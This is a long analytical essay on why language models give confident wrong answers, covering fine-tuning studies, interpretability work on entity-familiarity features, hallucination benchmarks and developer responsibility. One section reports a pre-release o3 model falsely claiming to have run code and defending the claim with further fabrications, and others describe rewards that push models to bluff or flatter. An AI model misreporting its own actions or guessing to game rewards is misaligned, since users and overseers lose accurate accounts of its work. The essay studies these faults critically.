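Fine-tuning a model to imitate answers that contain unfamiliar facts may teach it to answer without a basis. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this long-standing conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model.

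They first estimated what the model already knew by collecting 170 answers to each of many short factual questions, with varied examples in the prompt. If all 170 were wrong, they classified the fact as unknown. For example, when asked where Benedict is located, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but not the correct answer, Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

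The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions was lower. When half the fine-tuning facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. A copy fine-tuned only on unknown facts did far worse. On questions the base model had reliably answered correctly, it scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data.

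Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned to give ungrounded answers. It may instead have forgotten facts, since learning new ones changes the same parameters that store the old ones. Either change would produce the same error, such as a wrong date for a birthday. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a later paper on the same effect, includes a "forgetting law" in its analysis.

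A further run gets closer to the choice between guessing and abstaining. The researchers kept the questions about unknown facts but changed the reply the model had to imitate to "I don't know". Multiplying out their figures for a half-unknown set after 50 passes gives these results on the test questions:

| Reply taught for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
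| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Both copies started with the same gaps in their knowledge. Changing the reply cut wrong answers by about two thirds, but also reduced correct answers by 4.4 percentage points. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Kang and others similarly found in 2024 that fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions with the kind of reply that the fine-tuning data had paired with unfamiliar examples.

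This is a plausible alternative to the reward account, because neither copy received a reward and the one that learned true answers never abstained. It fits the experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on reference answers eliminated abstention as thoroughly as a binary reward did. A developer could remove every binary reward from post-training and still get a model that guesses, if the example answers taught it to. Under both explanations, the developer's training, not ignorance alone, determines what the model does when it has no answer.

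Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, PaLM 2, with short answers, and developers have since changed their methods. The paper notes that Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining. Google's report on Gemma 2 says that including examples that encourage refusals improved factuality. Such precautions make the conjecture a weaker explanation for fabrication, though it remains a good one where developers don't take them.

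### When a name seems familiar

Post-training can also teach a model to abstain and still leave it with a faulty sense of when to do so. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how this works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that appear with a particular kind of content, and worked out which features strengthen or weaken others. For a question about which sport someone plays, the process goes roughly like this:

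1. The chat format switches on "can't answer" features, so the default is to abstain.
2. Any name switches on "unknown name" features, which strengthen the default.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him switch on "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

Nothing suppresses the model's default of declining to answer when it sees the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, so it apologizes that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers removed the chat format and had the model continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The tendency to guess was therefore already there, and the researchers attribute the abstention to fine-tuning.

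To test this explanation, researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of basketball.

The same mechanism explains a mistake the model made on its own. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which held back the default. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined without intervention when they asked about a less famous researcher. Evidently the model had treated recognizing a person as knowing the person's work. A question about a minor celebrity's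 birthday can lead to the same error.

This account of the circuit is incomplete. Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and interventions had to be much stronger than the model's ordinary activity to have an interesting effect. The researchers also chose cases in which their method worked. They say it is unclear whether the features reflect any deeper awareness of what the model knows, since the model may just be guessing from the name.

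In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in smaller open models. They asked Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then searched for features that separated the two groups across all four types of entity. One feature responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the invented player Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men".

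They found these features in the base model, before any chat training, but the features also affected the chat model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions, and erasing it greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, although on average it reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

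Ferrando and colleagues also found that later parts of the model, which normally attend to the name to retrieve facts about it, do so less when the "unknown" feature is strong. The feature therefore encourages refusal and also hinders recall. It exists before chat training, so that training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behavior. A reward that never favors abstention might weaken that connection, or let a fainter familiarity signal override it. Neither study varied the reward, so this remains a guess.

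### How much a model registers of its own uncertainty

A model can recognize a name without knowing the requested fact, so the best signal would concern the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues searched for one in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B. Using only questions the model had answered, they examined its internal activity just before each answer began. One feature tended to be stronger before wrong answers than before correct ones. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation".

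This feature scored 73.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. If you picked one wrong and one correct answer at random, the feature would be stronger before the wrong one about 73% of the time. If its strength follows a bell curve of equal width in both groups, a cut-off that withholds half the wrong answers would also withhold about 19% of the correct ones. If half the model's answers were wrong to begin with, about 38% of the remaining answers would be wrong. That would be useful to a developer, but the feature is far from a reliable way to detect wrong answers.

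Gemma 2 has internal features for "known" and "unknown" entities, but it made poor use of them when asked about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter version whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the "known" feature pushed it slightly further towards "yes". A signal that researchers can read from a model's internal activity may therefore have little effect on what the model says about itself.

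Müller and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kadavath and others, which found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could judge their own answers. This is consistent with OpenAI's charts for the pretrained GPT-4.

Perhaps the best evidence that a model can *use* such a signal is Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which the copy of Llama trained with the ternary reward abstained selectively. But training may have sharpened the signal as well as taught the model to act on it, so the result doesn't prove that the original model could tell its good answers from its bad ones as well as the trained copy could.

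There is fairly strong evidence that some models have an internal signal for lacking an answer, and that this signal affects whether they abstain. The evidence on how accurate the signal is is much weaker. The studies of model internals cover a few small open models and selected cases from one commercial model, all from 2024, and current flagship models may be better or worse. Guo and Li's analysis also suggests that some false claims occur without this signal.

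This matters for blame because ignorance alone can't explain why a model answered when it had a usable signal of its own uncertainty. With different training, it could have said "I don't know" instead. The cause might be a binary reward, but it could equally be fine-tuning on answers the model had no basis for, or a familiar name that overrode the signal. When asked repeatedly for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time, so its uncertainty was visible across its answers. None of these studies examined whether the model's internal state reflected the same uncertainty before it answered.

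## What tests of released models show

Tests of released chatbots cover the products people use, which most studies of model internals do not, but the testers see only the replies. They typically ask thousands of short factual questions and mark each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. Reports then summarize the results as a "hallucination rate", a term that has two meanings.

### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

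OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses it for the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain this definition in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), their paper on the company's test of the same name.

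In OpenAI's companion article, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, and their figures are enough to calculate both rates:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 33% |

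Both rates favor the newer model here, but they can also disagree about which of two models is better. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 2. Another gets 20 right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 40. The first model gives fewer wrong answers (8% against 40%), but its rate in the second sense is higher (80% against 50%), because it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right, compared with 40 of 80 for the second model.

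The first rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how often a model will mislead them. The second is more relevant to fabrication because it concerns what a model does when it has no right answer to give. But a model can reduce either rate to zero by never answering, and a lucky guess counts as knowledge in both.

Journalists sometimes confuse the two definitions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of total answers because they add up to 142%. The figures are consistent under the second definition. The model did not answer 46% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 88%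 of those, or about 40% of all questions.

### What o4-mini's extra guesses bought

o4-mini got 2 more questions in 100 right than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong. If the two models knew the same facts, the older one's additional answers were right about 4% of the time. On accuracy alone it still wins. Any penalty above roughly 0.04 points per error reverses the order.

The newer model was also unreliable. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 48 and got 26 of those wrong. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, it would score −4, slightly worse than a model that never answers, and o4-mini would score −51.

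In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran the two models again, this time through a commercial service with default settings. They asked the questions alone, then added a line saying that only fully correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
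| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

This result is better evidence about the cause of wrong answers than the original comparison, because nobody retrained the model. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 21% or 77% of the questions depending on one added instruction, and its knowledge was the same in both cases, so ignorance can't explain the difference.

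GPT-5-mini also chose its abstentions well. When it could abstain, it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right, so it would have been right on roughly 9% of the questions it had declined. This is better evidence that a commercial model has a usable sense of uncertainty than the studies of internals provide, although it doesn't show how the model arrives at it.

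### Telling four models what an error costs

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT proposed "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Three replies to one odd question prove little, but their paper also includes a much larger test.

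In February 2026, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The notes accompanying the code for their paper, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations", list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. They first asked each question alone, then repeated it with four versions of an open rubric, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error.

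They also tried a consistency check. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and the software replaces the answer with "I don't know" if they don't. The paper reports scores with and without a penalty of one point, and subtracting one from the other gives the share of wrong answers to within about a point. These are the results when the models saw only the question:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
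|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Without the check, Gemini and Claude gave wrong answers about equally often. Gemini answered far more questions correctly than Claude, but it gave wrong answers to nearly all the rest instead of abstaining, while Claude abstained on about half of the questions it didn't get right. By Artificial Analysis's definition, the hallucination rates would be about 97% for Gemini and 48% for Claude.

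When the prompt told Claude to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Assuming it then answered every question, it correctly answered about a quarter of those it had previously declined, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer. Claude therefore also tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong, though less strongly than GPT-5-mini did.

The consistency check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only about a third of Claude's, possibly because Claude had already declined many of the questions on which its answers would have varied. The check misses a wrong answer when the model gives it twice or fails to detect that its answers are inconsistent.

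The open rubric tested whether the models would guess less when told that wrong answers would lose points, and they did. With a stated penalty of one point, Grok's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.46. With one exception, each increase in the penalty made each model abstain more.

The four models still didn't abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the models were instructed to answer only when they were more than 75% likely to be correct.

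This result is mixed evidence for the reward explanation. If models guess because training rewarded guessing, a prompt that sets a different reward should change their behavior, and it did to some extent. The excess answers have at least two possible explanations: training may have made guessing a habit that an instruction only partly overrides, or the models may overestimate their chances of being right. A binary reward could contribute to both, since Damani and colleagues found that training on correctness alone left their model overconfident. But the memory limits that Guo and Li describe could also contribute to both, and they don't involve reward.

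Kalai and colleagues warn that the experiment is not a controlled comparison between companies. They used default settings, did not try to equalize cost, and had another language model, GPT-4.1, grade the answers. All four models now have successors.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis keeps a more current record. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced the company's test, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and an abstention earns 0. The company scales the total to run from −100 to 100.

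At the launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored slightly above zero. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models but lost points by guessing. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, which the announcement gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another.

Scores have risen a great deal since. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 13, and by September 2026 Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44. The October 2026 revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The top scores on it are 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

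Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, 68%. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions and abstained or given a partial answer on the other 10%. Of every 32 questions it didn't get right, it answered about 22 wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. This rate excludes the questions it got right, so it doesn't mean the model was usually wrong. Across all the questions, it was right about three times as often as it was wrong.

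Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy is not among the headline figures but follows from the other two numbers. If *a* is the share of right answers,

a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54

which gives an accuracy of about 59%, with about 5% wrong. The choice between the two models then depends on what an error costs:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
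|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable and Carbon tie at a penalty of about half a point. Fable would suit someone brainstorming answers to check later, and Carbon would be safer for a hospital that needs a patient's date of birth.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, 4%, so it was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. It is not among the three highest scorers, so its score is at most Fable's 46, which puts its accuracy below about 49%. Argon therefore gave no full answer to roughly half the questions or more. A user would get very few false answers from it, but also fewer correct answers than from Fable.

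A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful. In the earlier edition of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The leaderboard can also contain odd results. An early 2026 edition from Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, although the same model had a rate of 48% at launch.

A large rise in the second kind of rate can also reflect only a small increase in wrong answers. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an increase in the rate from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8%, or fewer than two more per 100 questions. Right answers rose by almost exactly the same amount, so the overall score didn't change.

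On these numbers, a developer would prefer Fable 5.1 if it judged versions by accuracy and Fable 5 if it subtracted three points per error, so the scoring rule could influence which model a company releases. The scores aren't evidence that this happened at Anthropic, which had many other reasons to release the newer model. They also partly reflect other Claude models, because Anthropic's software sends those models the requests that its safety filters flag.

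Developers don't appear to have trained their models on the tenth of the test's original questions that Artificial Analysis published. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets ranked the models almost identically. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have scored noticeably higher on them.

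The top score on the original questions rose from about zero to 44 while Artificial Analysis and others kept using influential tests with binary grading, such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Binary grading may have slowed the improvement but evidently didn't stop it, although part of the gain comes from greater knowledge.

### Reasoning models

Developers often use verifiable rewards to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps. If rewarding correct final answers discourages released models from abstaining, the effect should appear in reasoning models.

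In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including many questions that a model should decline to answer. Some of these have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise or omit a necessary fact. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of such training. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction increased abstention but didn't solve the problem.

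This agrees with what Shi and colleagues found when they trained models on competition mathematics. But it is weaker evidence about rewards than it seems, because reasoning training doesn't always use them. Some developers instead train a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. If those solutions nearly always end in an answer, imitation could suppress "I don't know" just as fine-tuning on reference answers did in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

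The finding also doesn't hold for every later model. In spring 2026, the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, on Artificial Analysis's test. The questions in that test have answers, while many in *AbstentionBench* don't, so the two results are compatible. But a reasoning model can evidently learn to decline factual questions.

Reasoning models can also fabricate accounts of their own actions. In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research organization Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an OpenAI reasoning model. The version they tested had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run code. When users questioned the claim, the model tended to defend it with more fabrications. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

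These are confident fabrications about the model's own actions, and the honest answer would have been "I can't run code here". A test like SimpleQA would not detect these fabrications.

The Transluce researchers suggested several possible causes. Rewarding correct final answers might encourage a model to bluff about how it got them. A model that had used a code tool in training might act as if it still had one. The software also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached a result, the model no longer had access to those steps. It could either say that it didn't know or make up a plausible account. Testing these hypotheses would have required access to OpenAI's training.

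Fabrication is also hard to test for in long pieces of work, because one invented detail can sit among many correct ones. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, with 120 private tasks, in which a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. This rule penalizes fabrication in a way that ordinary accuracy tests don't. But it doesn't directly reward a model for leaving a gap and saying so, and if the model would fail the task anyway, inventing the missing part doesn't lower its score.

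### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Most of these comparisons are between finished products. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* is a rare case of a company publishing figures for a commercial model before and after post-training. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the model's calibration error rose from 0.7% before post-training to 7.4% after.

The comparison keeps the model's pretraining fixed, so something in post-training must have caused the change, but post-training had more than one component. OpenAI measured confidence by the probabilities of the letters A to D, and a model that has to pick a letter can't abstain, so the charts don't show whether GPT-4 invented more birthdays after post-training. The charts are also more than three years old.

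Kalai and colleagues note that in later tests on Humanity's Last Exam, most models had calibration errors above 70%, at a time when every reported accuracy was below 30%. Errors that large are a serious fault, but they can't be compared with GPT-4's 7% because the questions were very difficult and confidence was measured differently.

### Why the same results fit several causes

OpenAI could try to raise a model's abstention rate from o4-mini's 1% to gpt-5-thinking-mini's 52% in several ways, any of which might produce the same row in the SimpleQA table. It could add a reward for abstaining, as Wei and colleagues did, fine-tune the model on examples that end in "I don't know", or tell its raters to prefer an honest refusal to a wrong answer. It could also put a hidden instruction before each question without changing the model.

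Developers change many things between releases, including the training text, the example answers, the rewards, the tools and the hidden instructions, and outsiders usually can't find out which changes mattered. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Gemini 3 Pro's training methods, number of parameters and design details as undisclosed. A model's rate of wrong answers therefore doesn't show whether its developer used a binary reward or rewarded abstention.

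Not every wrong answer is a confident fabrication. These tests grade every answer, even one that begins "I would guess", as right, wrong or abstained. The categories don't record tone, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the tests can't establish how many of the wrong answers sounded certain.

The tests do, however, count against the idea that an accurate model must make frequent errors. OpenAI's o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as another OpenAI model released within months of it, though their accuracy was almost the same. A model about as accurate as o4-mini could therefore have abstained much more often, but only OpenAI's training records could show why o4-mini didn't.

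## Whether responsibility can rest with an objective

If those records showed that o4-mini had learned from a binary reward, that would explain why the model so rarely abstained, but it wouldn't settle who is to blame for the false answers. A reward can be a cause in the sense that Porter and colleagues use, but it doesn't meet their conditions for blame, because a formula can't foresee consequences or choose otherwise.

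If a bank pays its sales staff only by commission and some of them sell insurance to customers who don't need it, the pay scheme explains the sales but doesn't excuse the managers, because they wrote it. The sales staff share the blame, since they could have refused. A language model can't share blame in this way, so any blame must fall on people and institutions.

The managers might answer that they wanted sales and never wanted anyone cheated. A developer can reply similarly, because the engineers who reward correct answers may never have thought about bluffing. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an "unintended outcome" of training objectives and evaluation incentives. But unintended harm can still be blameworthy, depending on whether the developer could foresee the false answers, how much it controlled what produced them, and whether it had a reasonable alternative.

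### What developers could foresee

A developer can know that a model will invent many birthdays without knowing which ones, much as an insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn down in a year. Nobody at DeepSeek could have predicted that its model would give Kalai's birthday as 03-07, but a reward affects millions of answers, so a developer needs to foresee only the rate of invented answers.

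OpenAI knew that o4-mini often gave false answers, but it may not have known how much its own rewards contributed. Kalai and colleagues cite an error rate above three quarters on SimpleQA from the model's system card, the report OpenAI published with the model in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in the same card that more research was needed to understand the cause of the hallucination results.

The incentive to guess was already understood. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow for the idea that penalizing errors controls how often a system abstains. An engineer who gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same reward can work out in a few lines of math that guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The size of the effect on a real chatbot was harder to foresee, and most of the experiments that measured it in language models date from 2025.

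In OpenAI's September 2025 companion article, Kalai and colleagues write that "errors are worse than abstentions" and that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. OpenAI can hardly claim not to have considered the problem since then. Other developers can read the article too, and they can be blamed for not knowing what a careful company would have found out.

The harm was also foreseeable. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, describes how Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, put invented passages into transcripts of medical conversations. It warns that people may treat generated text as if it came from a traditional source. A developer therefore can't assume that users will check an answer that shows no sign of doubt.

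### What developers say they want

The best evidence of what OpenAI has chosen is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which dates from May 2024, "Express uncertainty" was already on the list of default behaviors. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) puts the possible outcomes in order, from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
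2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

One of the Spec's examples concerns an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. A model may well have memorized the hash of "hello", which appears all over the web. For "gremlin", whose hash does not, the recommended reply is to admit uncertainty and suggest a tool that can compute it. Giving a made-up hash is a violation even if the reply begins with "I believe", and a worse one without that qualification. When a user poses a hard mathematics problem, replying "This question is too hard for me" without trying is also a violation, as is giving a confident wrong solution.

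This order conflicts with binary grading, which scores the last three outcomes the same. But a reward needs numbers, which an order doesn't supply. If a developer assigned the five outcomes 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2, the best policy would be to abstain below about 38% confidence, hedge between 38% and 88%, and answer plainly above that. Changing only the last two values, to −0.05 and −0.1, would preserve the order, but the best policy would then be to abstain only below about 6% and state anything above 20% as plain fact. A model could follow that policy, be wrong in nearly four out of five of its least certain plain answers, and still fit OpenAI's ranking.

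OpenAI labels the section on uncertainty a "Guideline", its weakest category, which the context of a conversation can override. Only an explicit instruction can override the rule against lying, which also requires the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence. Stating an invented birthday as fact breaks at least the spirit of that stronger rule.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where relevant and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic says it uses the document in training.

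### What developers control

A company can publish a rule and fail to train its models to follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, and doesn't claim that the company's models already meet it. OpenAI is also admitting control over its models' behavior, because a company can only train towards a target if its training affects that behavior.

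Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models meet that target. They gave each model 596 short test conversations and had GPT-5 Thinking judge whether the replies complied. By that measure, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. OpenAI employees designed the test, and GPT-5 Thinking, the judge, was also the model that scored highest. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The conversations cover 225 separate clauses, with between two and three per clause, so the totals give little information about abstention. The results do show that a developer can write down the behavior it wants, measure it and compare one release with the next.

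OpenAI also reported, in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, that it gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for instance because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. This is close to the remedy that Shi and colleagues tested on mathematics problems. The claim is self-reported, and the card gives no reward values or training data, but it is direct evidence that a major developer could reward this kind of honesty. The card predates the preprint by Kalai and colleagues.

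OpenAI's account of flattery in GPT-4o is the clearest public case of a developer tracing a fault to a reward. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update within days because the model had become too agreeable. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because trials with users looked good. By this account, OpenAI chose the reward, had a warning, and could undo the change quickly. No company has published a comparable account for confident fabrication.

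Developers have limited control over fabrication. Che and colleagues found that penalties can make a model stop answering altogether, and Guo and Li's result implies that some confident errors will remain whatever reward is used. A developer who penalized errors, checked the results and still released a model that sometimes invents a birthday would bear far less responsibility than one who never checked.

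The documents also keep changing. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". *AbstentionBench* had found that models abstain too rarely on several kinds of questions, including those with false premises, and the pre-release o3 model had claimed to run code without having a tool for it. OpenAI evidently thinks it can specify and improve this kind of behavior.

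### What developers could do instead

Developers had several alternatives, including a ternary reward, fine-tuning examples that end in "I don't know", better instructions for raters, and software that withholds doubtful answers. Not all of these had been well tested when o4-mini came out. The experiments by Wei and colleagues, which varied the reward for abstaining, appeared months later. But Gekhman and colleagues had shown in 2024 that "I don't know" examples sharply reduce wrong answers, and Meta and Google had reported taking related precautions with their own models.

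An alternative must also be reasonable, and every remedy so far loses some correct answers. A company could defensibly let a brainstorming tool offer unlikely guesses if it told users. The same setting would be hard to defend in a product for hospitals. The decision to sell one model for both purposes, with the same tendency to guess and no warning, may therefore be more blameworthy than the reward.

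Judging a particular company would require knowing whether anyone there weighed these drawbacks, and no internal memo that would show this is public. A memo showing that staff compared two rewards and chose the one that produced more fabrication, because the resulting model scored better on a leaderboard, would be strong evidence for blame. A memo showing that the more cautious model refused half of all ordinary requests would be a good defence.

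### Many hands

The developer isn't the only party that influences what a chatbot does with a question it can't answer:

| Party | What it controls | What it could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, rewards, choice of release, published scores | Reward abstention and report errors separately |
| Benchmark authors | The scoring rule | Penalize errors and state the penalty in the prompt |
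| Leaderboard operators | Which number determines the ranking | Rank models by a score that subtracts errors |
| Raters | Individual comparisons, within their instructions | Prefer "I don't know" to a date they can't verify |
| Firms that deploy a model | Hidden instructions and surrounding software | Add a search tool or a consistency check |
| Users | What they rely on | Check important answers |

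The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this situation "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a system, the person whose action came just before the harm may not be the one who made the important decision, and everyone can blame someone else. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. She listed blaming the computer as a separate obstacle to accountability. Blaming the training objective is a more technical version of the same excuse.

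Nissenbaum argued that accountability is hard to trace when many hands are involved, and that it should be demanded more firmly, through explicit standards of care and strict liability. Another reply comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed out in 1974 that holding one person responsible doesn't leave less responsibility for others. If two people push a car off a cliff, the blame isn't split in half between them. Likewise, if a benchmark's designers should have penalized errors, a developer who should have rewarded abstention is no less responsible.

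The shares of responsibility can still be unequal. A rater who has a minute for each comparison and can't look anything up has little control over the reward, and a user has even less. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study usually looked up an answer after a hedged reply but rarely after a plain one, so it is hard to blame users for not checking a fabrication when the product gave no sign of uncertainty.

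A firm that deploys a chatbot has more control. It knows what its customers will ask and how a mistake would harm them, often better than the developer does. A hospital that lets a general chatbot supply patients' birthdays without connecting it to the patient records has made a serious mistake of its own, whatever reward the developer used to train the model.

Benchmark authors have less influence than the argument about incentives suggests. SimpleQA distinguishes wrong answers from questions that a model didn't attempt, so anyone who reports the results can show both. Kalai and colleagues observe that its accuracy is often the headline figure anyway, "despite its authors' intentions", and they cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Google chose to advertise accuracy even though the benchmark also measured errors.

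### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only to the extent that they can know and control what it will do. Neither the makers nor the operators of a machine that keeps learning can predict its behavior in every situation. He concluded that if such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

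Matthias's argument works well for a single invented date, but less well for the rate at which a model invents facts, which developers can measure before release and change by training. The chatbots discussed here also differ from the machines that worried Matthias most, because a developer usually fixes a model's parameters before releasing it, and everyone then uses the same version. The developer can test that version for weeks, but still can't predict what users will ask or which words the model will happen to select.

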